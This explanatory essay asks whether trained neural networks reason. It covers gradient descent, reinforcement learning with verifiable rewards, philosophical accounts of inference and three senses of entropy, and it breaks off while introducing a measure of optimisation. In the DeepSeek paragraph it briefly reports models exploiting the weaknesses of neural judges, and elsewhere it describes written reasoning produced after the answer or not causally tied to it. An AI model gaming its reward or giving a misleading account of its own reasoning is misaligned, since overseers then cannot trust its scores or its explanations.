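# Can a Trained Neural Network Reason? The Argument from Entropy Reduction and Its Critics

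## Training a network, and the dispute about what results

The argument from entropy reduction tries to explain how a machine could come to reason. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and its competitors, starts as a large collection of random numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time until the program's outputs score well against some goal. According to the argument, this goal-directed ordering of a random state is how reason arises. Proponents use entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, to quantify the disorder that training removes. The argument has no single author. Parts of it appear in machine learning papers, philosophy and online essays, as do the replies. The bluntest reply is that training yields a set of numbers with no reason in it. Both sides rely on the mechanics of training, which are simpler than the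 size of the systems suggests.

### Weights and activations

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units, called neurons after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The values that the units compute are called activations.

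A trained network uses the same weights for every input but computes new activations for each one. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Stephen Wolfram plots these activations for a small trained network and shows that each input produces its own pattern.

Before training begins, somebody has to choose starting values for the weights. Setting them all to zero fails because units that start with the same weights compute the same thing, receive the same correction and so remain identical, as the University of Edinburgh's lecture notes *Fitting and initializing neural networks* explain. Random values avoid this problem. They also have to be small, because large ones can push some kinds of unit into a range where changing a weight barely changes the output, which makes training harder. Engineers therefore choose the "random state" at the start of the argument with some care. It is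 also random only in a limited sense. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) points out that the starting weights follow deterministically from a "seed", a number that the programmer can set.

### One training step

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far a network's outputs fall short of the goal. A simple example is the smallest possible network, which has one weight, $w$, and outputs $w \times x$ for an input $x$.

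Suppose $w$ starts at 0.1, the input $x$ is 2, and the target is 1. The output is 0.2, which is 0.8 too low, so the squared-error loss is 0.64.

To find out which way to move $w$, one computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as $w$ changes. For the loss $(wx - 1)^2$ the gradient is

$$2(wx - 1)x = 2 \times (-0.8) \times 2 = -3.2$$

The minus sign means that a larger $w$ would give a smaller loss. Gradient descent moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by the size of the gradient times a small factor, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1,

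$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.1 - 0.1 \times (-3.2) = 0.42$$

The output is now 0.84 and the loss is $0.16^2 = 0.0256$, so one step has removed 96% of the loss. Each further step cuts the remaining error to a fifth, so $w$ goes to 0.484, then 0.4968, and approaches 0.5. The starting point hardly matters in this case, since a weight that starts at 0.9 also ends up at 0.5. But the step size matters a great deal, because at a learning rate of 0.3 the weight jumps from 0.1 to 1.06, the loss rises to about 1.25, and every further step increases it. In bigger networks both choices matter, and the University of Colorado's teaching slides *05 Optimization* list a good starting point and good step sizes as the two things to get right.

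Suppose the weight has settled at 0.5, so that the network outputs 5 when given 10. The one training example, an input of 2 with an output of 1, fits "halve the input", but it fits "subtract one" and "always answer 1" equally well. The network halves because its designer chose a form that can only multiply, and training contributed only the multiplier, 0.5.

Taken alone, the weight 0.5 does not represent halving or anything else. If a network has two weights in a row, so that its output is $w_2 \times w_1 \times x$, the pair 1 and 0.5 halves the input, but so does the pair 4 and 0.125. Either weight can take any value except zero if the other compensates. According to the Edinburgh notes, individual weights in networks of ordinary size are also often arbitrary and hard to interpret in isolation, because swapping all the weights of two units in a layer does not change what the network computes.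 Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What are Weights?* puts the model's "knowledge" in quotation marks and attributes it to the learned weights together, as one configuration of billions of values.

The one-weight network has a disposition to give 1 for 2, which belongs to the weight and the multiplication together. This does not settle much, because a pair of gears with a two-to-one ratio has the same disposition, and nobody says that gears know how to halve. However, a record of past errors set the network's weight but not the gears' ratio, and some defenders of machine reason think this difference is important.

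### From one weight to a trillion

Language models learn by the same procedure with many more weights. The larger model in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, has 1.02 trillion weights, about 42 billion of which are active at a time. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient for each weight, and an optimiser then adjusts all the weights slightly at the same time. Developers train a model in stages, each with a different goal.

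Pre-training comes first and uses most of the data. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Nobody has to label the data, because the target is always the next token in the text. Xiaomi pre-trained its larger model on 30 trillion tokens. Human writing is full of explanation and argument, so a network that gets good at predicting it also learns the forms they take. Floridi and colleagues give the example of "because", which tends to introduce a reason.

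The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Post-training makes it useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on selected examples, such as problems with step-by-step solutions written by people. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training uses a score instead of target text. The score may come from human preferences. As Kempt and Lavie (2026) describe in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, people rank the model's answers, a second network learns to imitate the rankings, and that network then scores answers automatically.

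For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without the judge, because a program can check the answer. This training stage, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, comes closest to what the argument from entropy reduction describes. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the simplest form of the reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it does not.

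In one training step, the model writes several attempts at each problem, which differ because each token involves a weighted random draw. A program scores them. In a common version of the method, each attempt gets credit relative to its group's average. If 4 attempts out of 16 are right, the average score is 0.25, so a right attempt is 0.75 above the average and a wrong one 0.25 below it. The update changes the weights to make the tokens of better attempts more probable and those of worse attempts less probable. When all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, there is nothing to compare, and Xiaomi's system discards the group. A step in that system covers 1,568 problems with 16 attempts each, or about 25,000 in total. Over the whole run, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a test of programming ability, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Besides pass or fail results, Xiaomi used graders that also compare attempts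 with one another for quality, which accounted for 12.7% of the computing cost.

The scoring rule doesn't specify how the model should reach the answer. The best-known example of what this kind of training can produce is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward with two equal parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the working between designated markers. The developers avoided using neural networks as judges because they had seen models learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. During training, the model became more accurate on competition mathematics and its working grew longer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, concludes from this that reinforcement learning alone can bring out reasoning, with no human-written examples to copy.

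This result is the best support in the training record for the idea that a goal can produce reason, but only the last stage of training was done without human examples. The reinforcement learning on checked answers started from a pre-trained base model. That network was already far from random, and much of its order came from text that people had written while reasoning.

### Running the model

When training ends, the weights usually stop changing. When a user types a question, the network computes activations from it and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Engineers call this "inference", but in a dispute about reasoning that word could be confused with drawing a conclusion from premises, so "running the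 model" is clearer.

This loop computes no loss or gradient. Developers do update models after release, but that is more training. This distinction is a problem for any simple version of the argument. If reasoning consists in lowering the loss, a finished model does not reason when it answers a question, because its training is over. If reasoning happens while the model answers, it has to occur in the activations and the text, and training at best explains how the network became able to do it.

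Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, points out that little carries over from one token to the next. The model runs the same fixed function each time, and its output depends only on the text so far. For example, if a model always picks the most probable token and continues "The cat" with "sat", the rest of its output will be exactly what it would have produced if started on "The cat sat".

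That is also why it helps a language model to write a chain of thought, the intermediate text that comes before its answer. Each line becomes part of the input for the lines after it, so a partial result can shape the activations that lead to the next one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. One system answered "sugar cube" straight away. A second went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on a coffee bean. The first system also gave line-by-line reasons, but only after its answer, when they could no longer change it.

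Rewarding correct answers puts no direct pressure on the working to be valid, or to be what produced the answer, so the procedure guarantees less than its name suggests. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes this point. The format also comes partly from instruction, since the training prompt in that paper tells the model to think first and to put its reasoning between markers. Højer cites experiments in which even meaningless chains improved performance on some tasks, so something in the extra text other than the soundness of the steps must have helped.

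### The dispute

On one view, the order a goal produces is reason, or becomes reason when there is enough of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this view when it says reinforcement learning lets models "evolve reasoning skills autonomously". Kempt and Lavie do not appeal to entropy, but they also hold that a model can learn reasoning as a behaviour, by imitating successful reasoners and then refining the imitation. They consider the result a form of reasoning, though one that is brittle and not grounded in experience.

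Critics answer that the weights are only parameters. Højer describes a language model as a function that maps a text to probabilities for the next token. On this account, output that looks logical reproduces regularities in the training data, and nothing in the training objective enforces logical consistency. Floridi and colleagues say that models generate text from learned associations, and that the appearance of reasoning comes mainly from the people who wrote the training text and partly from the design of the chat window.

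Defenders reply that the brain is physical too, so if being made only of numbers rules out reason in a network, being made only of cells should rule it out in a brain. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander notes that evolution selected brains for survival and reproduction, and that on one theory each brain then learns by predicting what the senses will deliver next. A person doing a sum is still thinking about the sum. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the shorter argument that a file of 1s and 0s can still hold a picture of a red flower. The reply answers critics who rest their case on what networks are made of, but not Højer's complaint about consistency, which is about what networks do.

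## What it takes to reason

Whether a trained network can reason depends partly on what "reason" means. The word has at least three senses, and the dispute tends to mix them. The verb means drawing a conclusion from other things one accepts. The noun can mean a consideration that supports a conclusion, as wet streets support the belief that it rained. It can also simply mean a cause. *Comments on Boghossian* (Broome 2012) gives the example of a stick that looks shorter in water. The reason is that light bends at the surface, which would be true even if nobody had ever drawn a conclusion about it.

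The one-weight network in the previous section has reasons in this causal sense. Its weight rose because the gradient was negative. That explains the new value, but as the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued, the cause of a belief need not be a ground for it.

Another of Broome's examples is harder to classify. Karen drinks a potion because it contains cadmium, which she believes will do her good. Cadmium is poisonous, so its presence doesn't support drinking the potion. But it is still her reason for drinking it, because she treats it as a point in the potion's favour. It doesn't merely explain what she does, the way bending light explains why the stick looks short. Much of the philosophy of reasoning is about what it means to treat something as a point in favour of an action.

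### The taking condition

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) uses a simple example. A man wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet. He concludes that the streets are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. Boghossian asks what makes this an inference and not just three thoughts in a row.

Inference requires more than one thought causing another. Boghossian imagines a depressive whose thought "I am having so much fun" regularly and directly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The depressive does not infer the second thought from the first. Boghossian explains this with the taking condition, which he adapts from the logician Gottlob Frege. Someone who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. The premises need not actually support the conclusion,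 since people often reason badly.

The main motive for the condition is that reasoning seems to be something people do to work out what follows, not something that happens to them. The condition also explains why a mathematician should worry if somebody points out that a conclusion is only probable given the premises, while a scientist need not. They took their premises to give different kinds of support. It also explains why an ordinary person can't infer Fermat's Last Theorem in one step from the basic axioms of arithmetic, although it follows from them. Without the proof, they can't see the axioms as supporting the theorem. Boghossian makes an exception for people like the mathematician Ramanujan, who found many more facts about numbers obvious than most people do.

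Boghossian's account covers only conscious, voluntary reasoning. He sets aside the fast, automatic processing that psychologists call System 1, in which a conclusion simply comes to someone. He allows that such processing may involve no taking, but thinks a fully rational person must be able to check its results by conscious reasoning.

He also rejects a weaker version of the condition, which counts premises as a person's reasons if the person would cite them when asked. What people would say is good evidence of their reasons, but it cannot make something their reason, because a reason has to have led to the conclusion at the time. The system in the previous section that answered "sugar cube" first and gave its line-by-line reasons afterwards has the same problem.

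Other philosophers reject the taking condition. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that automatic processes inside a person cannot satisfy it, and concludes that it should be dropped. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it cannot account for all the knowledge that people ordinarily think they gain by inference. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, instead holds that a good account of inference should explain why it is impossible, or at least seriously irrational, to draw a conclusion while judging the inference to be bad.

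### Carroll's regress

Lewis Carroll's comic dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows what can go wrong if taking is explained in the obvious way, as a further belief that the premises support the conclusion. Nobody replied to it in Carroll's lifetime (Abeles and Moktefi 2017), but philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a short argument from Euclid:

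- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B and challenges Achilles to make him accept Z by logic. The conversation then goes as follows.

1. The Tortoise does not yet accept that Z follows. Achilles asks him to grant this as a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true.
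2. The Tortoise grants C and still does not accept Z. Achilles protests that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise points out that this is one more "if" statement, and has Achilles write it down as D.
3. The Tortoise grants D as well. To get from A, B, C and D to Z, he then needs E, which says that if those four are true, Z must be true.
4. Some months later Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

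Each time Achilles writes down that the premises imply the conclusion, that statement becomes another premise, and he needs a new statement that the longer list implies the conclusion. Adding statements to the notebook can't replace the step of inferring the conclusion from them.

In the rain case, the further belief would be that if it rained, and if rain means wet streets, then the streets are wet. If the man uses this belief as a premise, the regress starts. If it stays in the background, we need to know how a background belief differs from a premise. The natural answer is that people base their conclusions on premises and not on background beliefs, but the account was supposed to explain what it is to base a conclusion on a premise. Boghossian adds that such a belief could hardly justify the step, since the man would have to infer from it that the step is good.

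Treating taking as believing also demands too much sophistication of the reasoner. A boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree and thinks that his friend would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so the friend must be behind the hedge. The boy is reasoning, but he may have no idea of a premise, a conclusion or one belief justifying another. Kietzmann (2018) gives this problem and the regress as the two standard complaints against the view.

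Boghossian therefore turns to rules. Someone who infers follows a rule, such as modus ponens, which leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". But following a rule can raise the same problem. Suppose a woman follows the rule of answering every email that calls for a reply as soon as it arrives. If following it means grasping what the rule requires, noticing that an email has arrived and concluding that she must answer, then following a rule already involves an inference, and that inference would need a rule of its own. Boghossian ends up treating rule-following as unanalysable. He accepts the awkward consequence that it is then hard to see what natural process an inference could be.

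Carroll's regress is a problem for any account on which every inference needs a further belief as a premise, whether the reasoner is a person or a machine. A program can store modus ponens as a line of text, but the text does nothing until some mechanism applies it. People must also make some inferences without first consulting a statement that the inference is allowed.

### Following a rule without consulting it

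Broome also thinks that reasoning is rule-following, but he offers an analysis. He holds that reasoning is an operation on the contents of one's attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, that follows a rule and produces a new attitude. Following a rule means having a particular kind of disposition. Someone picking a number at random and someone adding 68 and 57 may both be disposed to say 125, but Broome says that the answer seems right relative to a rule only to the person adding.

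Seeming right, in this sense, involves recognising that the answer could be wrong and that checking it makes sense, and is not a feeling. A person who answers "54" to nine times six can check by subtracting 6 from 60, whereas there is no way to check a number picked at random. This kind of rule-following does not start the regress, because the person needs no belief about the rule. Broome thinks it still satisfies the taking condition, because a person who is disposed to draw the conclusion, and to whom drawing it seems right, implicitly takes the premises to support it.

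The view that reasoning is rule-following faces an objection from Wittgenstein. If whatever seems right to a person is right, the rule sets no standard. Broome (2016), in *Responses*, answers with the example of a person who adds up a long column of figures several times and gets slightly different totals. Each total seems right at the time, but the standard is the total the person would get most often over many attempts. Broome calls this tendency the person's steady disposition. The standard is the person's own, so it need not match correct arithmetic. A pupil who consistently gets 1004 from 1000 plus 2 is still reasoning, because he is following a rule, though not the one the teacher meant.

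The account also covers reasoning with intentions. Somebody who intends to raise money for famine relief, and believes that a sponsored marathon is the best means, may come to intend to run one. It is hard to find a belief that links these states. "If I raise money and the marathon is the best means, I will run it" could equally well lead the person only to predict that they will run. Broome concludes that the disposition, not a belief, connects them. He grants that in reasoning with beliefs the disposition may count as a linking belief, but he thinks this is incidental, just as having two legs is incidental to human beings' right to vote.

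Boghossian objects that a disposition merely causes behaviour, while a rule is supposed to guide it. Broome replies that people's circumstances and dispositions cause everything they do, so guidance can only be causation of this kind. This won't satisfy someone who thinks that rules explain dispositions, and Broome does not expect it to satisfy Boghossian. But it gives a positive account of rule-following, which Boghossian leaves unexplained.

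### Responding to reasons, with or without language

Another approach starts from the second sense of "reason", the supporting consideration. Reasoning often leads people to beliefs that their other beliefs support, so perhaps a change of mind counts as reasoning when it responds to that support. It isn't enough that the old beliefs support the new one, because one belief can cause another that it just happens to support. A useful check is to vary the support, for example by asking whether the man in the rain case would stop believing that the streets were wet if he learned that a roof covered them.

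This approach avoids the regress because it does not require a belief about support, but it has to distinguish reasoning from being rational. Broome discusses an imaginary angel whose attitudes are always kept coherent by automatic processes, so it never needs to reason and never does. Boghossian denies that such an angel would be fully rational, while Broome thinks it could be, and could even know what its beliefs rest on. Either way, its beliefs are perfectly ordered without any reasoning. Anyone who cites a system's order as evidence that it reasons therefore has to say something about how the order came about or what the system does with it.

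Cameron Buckner, among others who study animals, looks for the lower bounds of rational inference. According to *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025), inference requires neither conscious access nor language, and the brain needs no language-like code or set of logical rules. On this account, animals, processes inside a person and potentially some artificial systems could all infer. However, the account ties rationality and representation to information that matters to an organism, so a device does not qualify just by having a memory. The account also departs from the older use of "inference" to mean a conscious, rule-governed movement of thought, an objection the paper discusses.

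Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, stays closer to Boghossian. He treats inference as a way for humans and other animals to aim at an accurate and coherent picture of the world, and he sketches an unreflective kind of taking. If his account works, an animal could take one thing to support another without having any thoughts about support.

### A definition for testing language models

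Engineers need a definition that they can apply to a machine without first settling whether it has beliefs. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define reasoning as a search for a connection between the concepts in the input and the concepts in the output, through a chain of intermediate concepts. Given an input $x$, the system passes through a series of states:

$$s_1 = f_1(x), \quad s_2 = f_2(s_1), \quad \ldots, \quad s_k = f_k(s_{k-1})$$

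Each $f$ is one step, which the system chooses based on its current state. The process stops at the first state that passes the test $H(x, s_k) = 1$, meaning that the goal has been reached. A fixed sequence of five steps does not qualify as reasoning, however clever the steps are, because both the choice of steps and their number must depend on the states reached along the way.

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from memorisation and comprehension, which can also produce right answers. Memorisation is reproducing a text almost exactly. Comprehension, in their special sense, is relying on learned associations that survive rewording. When a model is asked where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, it can pick "populated areas" by association alone. Practice can also change which category a question falls into. The fourth school mathematics problem of some type may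 take reasoning, but after 10,000 of them the next may need only something like muscle memory.

A single run of a language model passes through a fixed number of layers, so on this definition it cannot take as many steps as a hard problem may need. A chain of thought avoids this limit. Højer, in contrast, holds that the usual definitions of reasoning do not fit transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

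Because a right answer can come from any of the three sources, Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to examine the steps a model writes as well as its answer. Their measures include the average share of valid steps and the share of problems in which every step is valid. If a model solves two problems in four steps each and makes one bad step in the second, it scores 87.5% on the first measure and 50% on the second. The answer may not depend on the written steps even when they are valid, so they also propose changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

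Nwadike and colleagues trace their definition to Descartes and especially to John Locke, who described reasoning as a search by way of intermediate ideas. Their definition is closest to Broome's among present-day accounts, since both describe a sequence of operations on contents and neither requires a separate belief that licenses each step. But the guide omits the attitude of seeming right, which Broome uses to distinguish reasoning from mere causation. The stopping test $H$ is at most a weak substitute, because a system can pass it without treating its answer as something that could be wrong. The guide's definition is also stricter than the philosophers' in one respect. Boghossian's rain case is a single step with no search, so under this definition it would seem to be comprehension rather than reasoning.

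### Four cases

A thermostat turns on the heating when the room falls below 20 degrees. It has no beliefs, so it cannot take one thing to support another. If it switches on at 17 instead, that is a fault by its owner's standard, but nothing seemed right or wrong to the thermostat. The cold is arguably a reason to heat the room, and the device does react to it, but it has no attitudes to revise in response. It also makes only one comparison, with no chain of intermediate concepts. An account that counted this as reasoning would have to count what nearly every control device does.

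A pocket calculator is harder to exclude. To divide 7 by 4, a calculator that works by repeated subtraction subtracts 4 once, leaving 3. It moves to the next digit and subtracts 4 from 30 seven times, leaving 2, then from 20 five times, leaving 0. The result is 1.75 after 13 subtractions. Each remainder determines what the calculator does next, and if it stops when the remainder is zero, the number of steps depends on the numbers being divided. This process has the form of search that Nwadike and colleagues describe, and only their requirement that the steps connect concepts excludes the calculator.

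Boghossian and Broome deny that a calculator reasons, for the same reasons they exclude the thermostat. The calculator has a steady disposition in Broome's sense, since it gives the same total every time, but it does not regard the total as right or possibly wrong. Its answers vary with the arithmetical facts that support them, so someone who thinks responsiveness is just reliable tracking should say that it reasons about sums. Most people would take that as a sign that tracking is not enough for reasoning.

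A student reciting a memorised proof has beliefs and consciousness, so her case shows what else the accounts require. If she does not understand the proof, she may well still believe that each line supports the next, because her teacher said so. But she moves on because she remembers what comes next, so she fails the second half of the taking condition. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, distinguishes an inference from an argument, and the student produces an argument without making the inferences. Her recital can seem right to her, and she can check it against the book, but the rule she follows is to repeat the text. If the book contained an invalid step, she would recite that too, so she is not responding to support either. Nwadike and colleagues would call this memorisation. A language model that has seen a proof many times in training could be in the same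 position.

The accounts disagree most about a chess player who sees the right move but can't say why. Boghossian does not require her to spell out her reasons, since he accepts that people may struggle to say exactly how their premises support a conclusion. But if the move comes to her with no awareness of what led to it, he would class this as System 1 rather than inference in his sense. If she can become aware that the weak king supports the attack, it may count as inference.

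The chess player does better on Broome's account. Her move seems right by the standard of good play, she knows that she could be wrong, and she can look again. She is probably reasoning if she works from the position in front of her and follows a rule that she can identify, even if only as "find the best move". On the responsiveness view, we can test her by moving a pawn so that the attack no longer works. If she then prefers another move, she was responding to the position. She should also meet the low standard for animals. For Nwadike and colleagues, though, an instant judgement after thousands of games looks like comprehension rather than reasoning, unless she searched without noticing.

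Only Boghossian requires that a person be aware, or able to become aware, of why she is moving to the conclusion. Broome's *Rationality Through Reasoning* limits active reasoning to conscious attitudes but does not require a special feeling or a conscious thought about support. The other accounts do not require consciousness, and the measurement guide does not require belief either. The verdicts in the table follow from the accounts as described, though proponents of those accounts might dispute some of the verdicts.

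| Account | Thermostat | Calculator | Reciting student | Chess player | Requires belief? | Requires consciousness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking condition (Boghossian) | No | No | No | No, unless she can become aware of her grounds | Yes | Yes |
| Rule-following (Broome) | No | No | No | Probably | Yes, or another attitude such as intention | Yes, of the attitudes, but no special feeling |
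| Responsiveness to reasons | No | No, unless tracking is enough | No | Yes, if her choice varies with the position | Usually | No |
| Lower bounds for animals | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Representations, perhaps not beliefs | No |
| Search (Nwadike and colleagues) | No | In form, but without concepts | No, memorisation | No, comprehension, unless she searched unawares | No | No |

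## Three things called entropy, and what training does to each

According to the argument from entropy reduction, training brings order to a random state. Whether that is true depends on which entropy is meant. The word can refer to the physical entropy of the computer running the training program, the spread of the weights across possible training runs, or the spread of the model's predictions over possible next tokens. Training affects each differently, and the physical entropy goes up.

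All three use a formula from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy of the distribution in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. For $n$ equally likely outcomes, the formula reduces to $\log_2 n$. Eight such outcomes give 3 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which one occurred.

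### Heat

Thermodynamic entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the possible microscopic arrangements of a physical system's particles. Lawrence notes in *Jaynes' World* that its formula has the same form as Shannon's, multiplied by Boltzmann's constant. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall.

In a post on algorithmic thermodynamics, Daniel C explains why an optimiser can reduce entropy in only part of the world. The laws of physics are reversible, so two different microscopic states never turn into the same one. But the one-weight network from the first section ends up at 0.5 whether it starts at 0.1 or 0.9, so the information about where it started must survive somewhere outside the weight. In an ordinary computer, that information leaves as heat when the circuits overwrite the old value.

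The entropy could also go into a memory. Maxwell's demon is an imaginary creature that opens a tiny door to let gas molecules through in one direction only. The gas becomes more ordered, but the demon has to record where each molecule came from, so the entropy of its memory rises by at least as much as the entropy of the gas falls. If the demon already has information about the gas, it can use this to lower the gas's entropy without raising entropy elsewhere, but the total entropy of the gas and memory together still does not fall, because that total already takes the information into account.

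The amounts are tiny compared with the heat that chips give off. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. If each of the trillion or so weights in Xiaomi's larger model takes up 16 bits, overwriting all of them once must release about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ joules, which a 100-watt bulb gives off in less than a billionth of a second. The heat from real chips depends on how much they compute, not on what the computation produces, so a failed training run gives off as much heat as a successful one. The heat therefore doesn't support the argument from entropy reduction, though the second law doesn't rule the argument out, since order can grow in one place while heat leaves it.

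### Weight entropy

Suppose an engineer trains the same network many times on the same data, with a new random start each time. Weight entropy measures the spread of the weights across these runs. The entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the units, so only changes in the entropy mean much. If the distribution of one weight becomes four times narrower but keeps its shape, its entropy falls by $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

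In the one-weight network, each step at a learning rate of 0.1 cuts the weight's distance from 0.5 to a fifth of its previous value. The spread across runs shrinks by the same factor, so each step removes $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, of weight entropy. This is the clearest case of what the argument describes. At a learning rate of 0.3, however, the same algorithm with the same goal multiplies the distance by 1.4 at each step, and the weight entropy rises by about half a bit per step.

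There is no simple guarantee that training lowers the entropy of a larger network's weights. A step of gradient descent narrows the spread of the weights in directions where the loss curves upward and widens it where the loss curves downward. Picking training examples at random adds some spread. Whether entropy falls overall depends on the relative size of these effects, and measuring the change directly for a large language model would take many complete training runs.

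Some of the remaining spread in the weights does not affect what the network computes, because the units in a layer are interchangeable. Ten hidden units can be ordered in $10!$ ways, or 3,628,800. If training runs differed only in this order, they would all learn the same function, but the weight entropy could still be $\log_2 10! \approx 21.8$ bits. For a layer of 1,000 units, it could be about 8,500 bits.

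The entropy of the final weight also depends on whether the data change between runs. Suppose the one-weight network always gets the input 2, but in each run the target is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The final weight is then 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2, and its entropy across runs is 2 bits. All of that entropy is information about the data. If the final weight had no entropy here, the network would have learned nothing about its target.

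At the start of training, a network's random weights already make some behaviours more likely than others. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studied networks that compute Boolean functions, which turn a row of yes-or-no inputs into a yes or a no. With seven inputs there are 128 possible rows and $2^{128}$ functions. Random weights strongly favour the simple ones, whereas choosing among all the functions with equal probability would almost always give one with no pattern. Mingard's upper limit on a function's probability falls exponentially with its complexity, and in the most orderly case ten extra bits of complexity lower the limit by a factor of 1,024.

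The bias toward simple functions depends on how large the starting weights are. Making them more variable can push some networks into what Mingard calls a chaotic regime, where the bias weakens and the trained network does worse on new data. The "random state" at the start of the argument therefore already contains some of the order that makes learning work. That order comes from the network's design and the scale of its initial weights.

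### Output entropy

Output entropy is the spread of the model's probabilities over the next token or answer. A model that spreads its guess evenly over 50,000 tokens has an output entropy of $\log_2 50{,}000$, or 15.6 bits. Its loss is also 15.6 bits a token, because it gives every token, including the one that comes next, a probability of 1 in 50,000. (The losses in the first section used natural logarithms. A probability of 0.25 costs 1.39 on that scale and 2 bits on this one.)

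Pre-training lowers the loss, but not all the way to zero, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. A sentence that begins "She opened the" could go on in many ways. The average loss has two parts:

$$\text{average loss} = H(\text{text}) + D$$

The first term, $H(\text{text})$, is the entropy of each token given the tokens before it. The second, $D$, is the loss added when the model's probabilities differ from the true ones, and it is never negative. The best possible model would reduce $D$ to zero, leaving an average loss of $H(\text{text})$ per token.

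Loss and output entropy are easy to confuse because they start out equal and usually fall together. But when a model is overconfident, its loss is higher than its output entropy. Suppose a text records tosses of a fair coin, and a model gives heads a probability of 0.9 every time. Its output entropy is 0.47 bits, but its average loss is 1.74 bits. Training will move the probabilities toward one half, which lowers the loss to 1 bit and raises the output entropy to 1 bit. So pre-training reduces output entropy only as far as the text is predictable, and must sometimes increase it.

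Reinforcement learning has no such floor. If only right answers earn a reward, a model can earn the full reward by putting all its probability on one of them, even when people might reasonably write many others. This tends to narrow the outputs further, and researchers have also lowered output entropy on purpose to see whether accuracy improves. But low output entropy doesn't show that a model is right, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an output entropy of zero.

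### One file of weights

People who say that a trained network is more ordered than an untrained one are often comparing two files, the weights before training and the weights after. Neither file has a Shannon entropy, because Shannon entropy is defined for a probability distribution and a single file is one outcome. One could compute the entropy of the frequencies with which values occur in a file, but shuffling the weights would leave that number unchanged and destroy the model.

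Daniel C discusses algorithmic entropy, which does apply to single states. The algorithmic entropy of a state is the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it. If all the particles of a gas are in one place, a short program can print the same coordinates over and over, so the state has low algorithmic entropy. The length depends on the programming language, but only slightly for realistic choices.

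By this measure, training may increase entropy, contrary to the argument. The starting weights are usually generated from a random seed, so a short program containing the random number generator, the seed and the network's shape can reproduce them exactly. For a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, a few thousand lines of code can replace a file of 16 trillion bits. The trained weights also depend on the training data. They can be described by the seed, the training code and all the data, but this description may well be longer than the file of weights.

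Nobody can be sure that no shorter description exists, because no program can work out the shortest description of every file. If the starting weights come from physical noise instead of a seed, the starting file almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, and training could make it more compressible. But with a seed, the random-looking file is the one with a known short description, so the argument can't rest on the idea that a random-looking file is disordered and a trained one is not.

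### Measuring optimisation

The argument also needs the goal-directed half of "goal-directed ordering". Optimisation is a process that moves a system toward states ranking higher by some measure. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to say how much of it has taken place. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky 2008), one counts the possible states that rank at least as high as the state reached, and compares this with the number of all possible states:

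$$\text{optimisation in bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{all possible states}}{\text{states at least as good}}$$

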